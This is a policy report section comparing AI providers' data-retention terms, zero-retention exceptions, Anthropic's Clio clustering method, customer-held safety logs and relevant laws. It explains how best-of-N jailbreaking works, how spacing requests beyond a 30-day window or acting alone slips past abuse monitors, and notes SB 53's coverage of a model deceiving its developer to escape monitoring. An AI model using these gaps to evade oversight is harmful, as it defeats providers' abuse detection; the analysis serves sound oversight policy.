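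Anthropic's documents are inconsistent about how long ordinary text is kept. *API and data retention* states that the company does not keep conversation content by default, except for what it calls Covered Models. But it also refers readers to the 30-day policy for the standard terms, so a cautious customer should assume 30 days. *Covered Models* lists six such models, three versions each of Fable and Mythos, and sets a minimum retention period of 30 days for them.

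Google's retention terms depend on where the customer buys access to Gemini. Google's *Additional usage policies* sets a 55-day retention period for the Gemini API, which developers use directly. On Google Cloud, Google logs prompts to most Gemini models only after a classifier detects suspicious activity, but may then keep them for up to 90 days. Customers with a negotiated master agreement are exempt by default.

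Microsoft's current terms don't specify how many days it keeps usage records. In a question on Microsoft's help forum, *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025*, Simon (2025) pointed out that an earlier version of the terms had set a 30-day limit. A Microsoft moderator replied that the limit still applied, but that reply is now almost two years old.

| Service | Terms as of | Ordinary text | Flagged text | Who may read it |
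|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's API | November 2026 | Up to 30 days | Longer if needed to prevent harm | OpenAI staff, unless an agreement excludes this |
| Anthropic's API, most models | June and November 2026 | Up to 30 days, or none by default | Up to 2 years | Anthropic staff, for flagged text |
| Anthropic's API, Fable and Mythos | November 2026 | At least 30 days | Up to 2 years | A small group of approved staff, for example after a flag |
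| Gemini API | May 2026 | 55 days | 55 days | Authorised Google staff, for flagged text |
| Most Gemini models on Google Cloud | November 2026 | Not logged for abuse checks | Up to 90 days | Authorised Google staff |
| Claude Fable on AWS | November 2026 | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days | AWS staff |
| OpenAI's proprietary models on AWS | Late 2026 | Not kept for abuse checks | Up to 30 days | Automated systems only |
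| OpenAI's models on Azure | May 2026 | Not stored for abuse checks | Samples, with no period stated | Microsoft staff, if necessary |

AWS's documents also differ on which Fable traffic its staff may read. The abuse detection page limits human review to flagged traffic, while the data retention page allows it for any request.

Some companies restrict how reviewers access customer records. At Microsoft, reviewers need a manager's approval and must use secured computers, where they look up individual requests by ID. Staff in the European Economic Area review traffic from models deployed there. Anthropic logs each time a reviewer opens a conversation, and reviewers cannot alter the log. These measures make it harder for employees to browse records out of curiosity, but most customers cannot verify that they work.

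### What zero data retention leaves out

Zero data retention usually requires the provider's approval and has several exceptions. OpenAI keeps images that it flags as possible child sexual abuse material, because US law requires it to report them. Anthropic can keep any flagged conversation for up to two years, even under a zero-retention agreement.

Some features also need storage to work. If the travel agency sends its overnight refund requests to Claude as a batch job, Anthropic keeps the data for 29 days. The API doesn't block the job or warn that it falls outside the agreement. Google stores prompts and answers for 30 days when the Gemini API uses Google Search to check facts, and customers can't turn this storage off.

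Providers often keep metadata after they stop storing text. Google's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* explains that Google Cloud still records token counts and response times for OpenAI's models. These records would still show a sudden jump in use of a stolen key. But on the Gemini API, Google removes network addresses and account IDs from the abuse log along with the text, so it loses evidence that could link accounts.

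A customer may also lose zero retention for a particular model. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasts the two companies' policies, but OpenAI's terms also let it withdraw zero retention for chosen models and customers with written notice. In one version of this change, OpenAI encrypts the stored text and allows human review only if the law requires it. In another, meant for investigating or preventing severe risks, it can keep flagged text and have staff read it.

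### What an investigation loses after 30 days

Suppose the fraudster from the earlier example gets a login page from a model on 10 March, a password e-mail on 20 April and help with web hosting on 25 May. No classifier flags any of the three requests, because each looks harmless. On 31 May, a victim reports the fake site and the provider begins to investigate.

| Provider keeps text for | Oldest text left on 31 May | Requests the investigator can read |
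|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 1 May | Web hosting |
| 55 days | 6 April | E-mail and web hosting |
| 90 days | 2 March | All three |

If text is kept for 30 days, the investigator sees one customer asking how to put a page online. The account's metadata may show calls on the other two dates, but not what the customer received.

The limit also makes it harder to detect the abuse before the victim complains. The requests are 41 and 35 days apart, so a monitor that can only read the last 30 days never has two of them to compare. A monitor like Magnet, which marks the components a user has obtained, could avoid this by keeping its row of ones and zeros after the provider deletes the text. But the marks cover only what experts thought to check for in advance. If investigators discover a new kind of attack in June, they can't search the deleted conversations from March for it.

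OpenAI may have taken up to 54 days to find the Medicare breach. If it had deleted the records of its training and test runs after 30 days, the record of the breach might have disappeared before anyone looked. Keeping these records raised fewer confidentiality questions than keeping a customer's would, because they were OpenAI's own.

### How Clio finds patterns with less human reading

A provider can also have software read the conversations and show people only summaries of large groups. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how Anthropic does this:

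1. **Summarise.** A language model notes the topic of each conversation and other attributes, such as the language. Its instructions tell it to leave out private information.
2. **Cluster.** Clio computes an embedding of each summary and groups similar ones. It uses k-means, a method that assigns each item to the nearest of a set number of centres, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats.
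3. **Discard small clusters.** Clio drops any cluster that contains too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. **Describe.** A model reads examples from each remaining cluster and writes a title and a short description, again without private information.
5. **Check.** A model reads the descriptions and removes any cluster whose description still contains private information.
6. **Display.** Analysts see the clusters in a hierarchy and on a map. They can colour the map by the share of refusals or by scores from safety classifiers.

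Suppose 300 accounts ask a model to write hotel messages requesting guests' card details. An analyst might see a cluster called "Write hotel messages about payment details", with a high classifier score but no guests' names. If only one fraudster made such requests, step 3 would probably remove the cluster. This privacy protection therefore also hides anyone who works alone, so the provider needs other monitors to find them.

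In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, Clio put 94% in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. In a privacy audit of 5,000 real conversations, none of the final clusters contained private information. Tamkin and colleagues defined private information strictly, to include anything that could identify a business with 15 employees.

The audit is encouraging, but 5,000 conversations produce far fewer than 5,000 clusters. If there were 100 clusters, finding no leaks would be consistent with a true leak rate of up to about 3%. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio offers no mathematical guarantee of privacy because its descriptions are free text.

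Clio helped Anthropic find a network of automated accounts using the free version of Claude to write spam for search engines. No single conversation revealed the coordination. Anthropic banned the accounts, which means someone had to trace the anonymous cluster back to them. Clio reduces how much of users' conversations people read, but enforcement still depends on identifying users.

The paper's published results come from consumer chats. Tamkin and colleagues excluded API, Team and Enterprise customers, as well as customers with zero retention. The results therefore don't show how well Clio would find a campaign like Alibaba's in API traffic. Missing data is a bigger obstacle to using Clio than cost. Running it on 100,000 conversations cost about $49, but it can't group conversations that the provider didn't store.

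### Letting the customer hold the records

OpenAI and Anthropic have both designed systems to get around this problem. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes Private Safety Processing, in which automated systems look for patterns across a customer's related interactions. The text stays on machines the customer controls, or on OpenAI's machines, encrypted with a key only the customer holds. OpenAI's staff receive the category and severity of an alert, while the customer receives the full alert and can choose to share the text.

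In August 2026, OpenAI was testing Private Safety Processing with early customers, and by November its API terms listed the system as an option. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reports that the system doesn't cover consumer versions of ChatGPT, which never had zero retention.

In Anthropic's version, described earlier, eligible customers store their own activity data and receive the flags. Anthropic began developing it with more than 100 companies. Some customers can use Fable with zero retention while they wait for it. On AWS, that exemption lasts until 31 December 2026.

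OpenAI's design handles a dishonest customer somewhat better, because OpenAI also receives an alert and can act on it. But its staff can't read the conversation to check whether the alert is correct, so an honest security firm that is wrongly flagged may have to hand over a client's confidential work to get its account back. A dishonest customer who controls the storage might also delete or alter records, so the provider needs a way to check that they are complete.

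Google has a related arrangement for Gemini 4 Argon (Cyber Permissive), a version of its model for security work. It can store logs in the customer's own cloud environment for up to 30 days while software converts the text into anonymised "shingles", short overlapping fragments that make near-copies easy to find. Google has no right to have staff read these logs if the customer has a master agreement.

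### The case for keeping less

Many customers must by law control who sees their data. The companies that Anthropic consulted include banks, which handle non-public financial information, and others that handle privileged legal documents or drug safety reports. Anthropic's reviewers may not have the clearance or training that the rules require. If another company starts storing a bank's data, the bank may also have to notify its clients and change its contracts.

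Longer storage also exposes more data in a break-in. At 4,000 calls a day, the travel agency has up to 120,000 exchanges in a 30-day store and would have about 2.9 million in a two-year one. Agreements to keep only flagged text reduce the number of exchanges at risk, but harmless ones are still stored because many flags are wrong. A provider with 5,000 false flags a day that kept them all for two years would hold 3.65 million harmless conversations.

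Employers can use long-lived records to watch their staff. Anthropic's Compliance API gives organisations access to records of their members' use, including transcripts from workplace apps such as Claude Code. Some of these transcripts stay available for six years by default. A company could use them to investigate a leak, but a manager could also search through years of an employee's questions.

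A court can also override a provider's deletion schedule. In May 2025, a US judge hearing The New York Times' copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The order covered ChatGPT conversations and API traffic, including text from people who had no part in the dispute. OpenAI's duty to keep new data ended on 26 September 2025. The court later ordered OpenAI to give the plaintiffs 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed.

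The order did not affect API customers with zero retention, because OpenAI had no stored text to preserve. This is good evidence that not storing data protects customers better than promising to delete it. But zero retention covers only the provider's copy. A court could still order the agency to preserve its own logs, and a reseller could have kept another copy.

### The case for keeping more

Anthropic bases its case on abuse that is visible only across many requests, such as espionage campaigns and best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of small variations of a prompt until one works.

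The experiments with stateful monitors support the claim that memory helps, but they don't show that a provider needs 30 days of it. An attacker can send hundreds of variations of a prompt in minutes, so one day of memory might be enough to catch best-of-N attacks. Detecting an espionage campaign may require weeks or months. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published how much its monitors' recall falls when they can read seven days of traffic instead of 30. Without that figure, customers can't judge how much safety they get from the extra storage.

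Anthropic wrote in its risk report that it expected its rule to be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention", as quoted in Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative*. It adopted the rule anyway, which suggests that it takes the risk seriously. But it has since offered some of those customers a temporary exemption, so it must consider the risk from them tolerable, at least for a few months. It still runs its real-time classifiers on their traffic.

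Stored conversations can also help a customer whose account is banned by mistake show that the work was legitimate. If the provider has deleted them, the customer's own log may be the only evidence, and the provider has no copy to compare it with.

A single deletion deadline for all records therefore seems too crude. Metadata and short marks, such as Magnet's, reveal less than full conversations and are useful for months. Unflagged text is more sensitive and rarely needed, so keeping it for only a few weeks is easier to defend. Providers should keep flagged text long enough for an investigation and an appeal, but could delete it sooner if a reviewer finds the flag was wrong.

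### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically, so that people can trace faults and monitor the systems. Companies that supply or use these systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months. The travel agency's chat assistant would not normally count as high-risk, but software that ranks the agency's job applicants would. If that software calls a model whose provider deletes everything after 30 days, the agency and its software supplier need their own logs. The Act does not generally require those logs to contain full prompts and responses.

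These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

The EU's data-protection law, the GDPR, lets companies keep personal data only as long as they need it for a stated purpose. It doesn't set a number of days, so a provider has to justify its own limit. Preventing fraud can be a valid purpose, but possible future usefulness is a weak one. If a provider replaces a person's name with a code, the law still covers the record as long as someone can link the code to that person.

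Other laws require reports of harm but contain little about everyday usage records. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models in the EU must document serious incidents and report them to the authorities. California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models (those trained with very large amounts of computation) to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act gives large developers 72 hours.

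| Law | Main duty | Applies to | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Record events and keep the logs for at least six months | Usage records | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | Document and report serious incidents | Reports of harm | 2 August 2025; enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| GDPR | Delete personal data when no longer needed | Usage records, as a limit | 25 May 2018 |
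| California's SB 53 | Report critical safety incidents within 15 days | Reports of harm | 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Report safety incidents within 72 hours | Reports of harm | 1 January 2027 |

US law requires a provider that finds child sexual abuse material to report it, and then to preserve the contents of the report for a year.

SB 53 sets a high threshold for reporting. Its definition of catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The law also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring. It usually would not cover stolen API keys, ordinary phishing or distillation campaigns, so a provider could detect thousands of these cases a year without having to report any under this law.

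If the fraudster did obtain travellers' data from the agency, the GDPR would normally require the agency to notify the data-protection authority within 72 hours of learning of the breach. The agency would also need to work out whose data the fraudster took, and would have only its own records to work from if its model provider had already deleted the relevant conversations.
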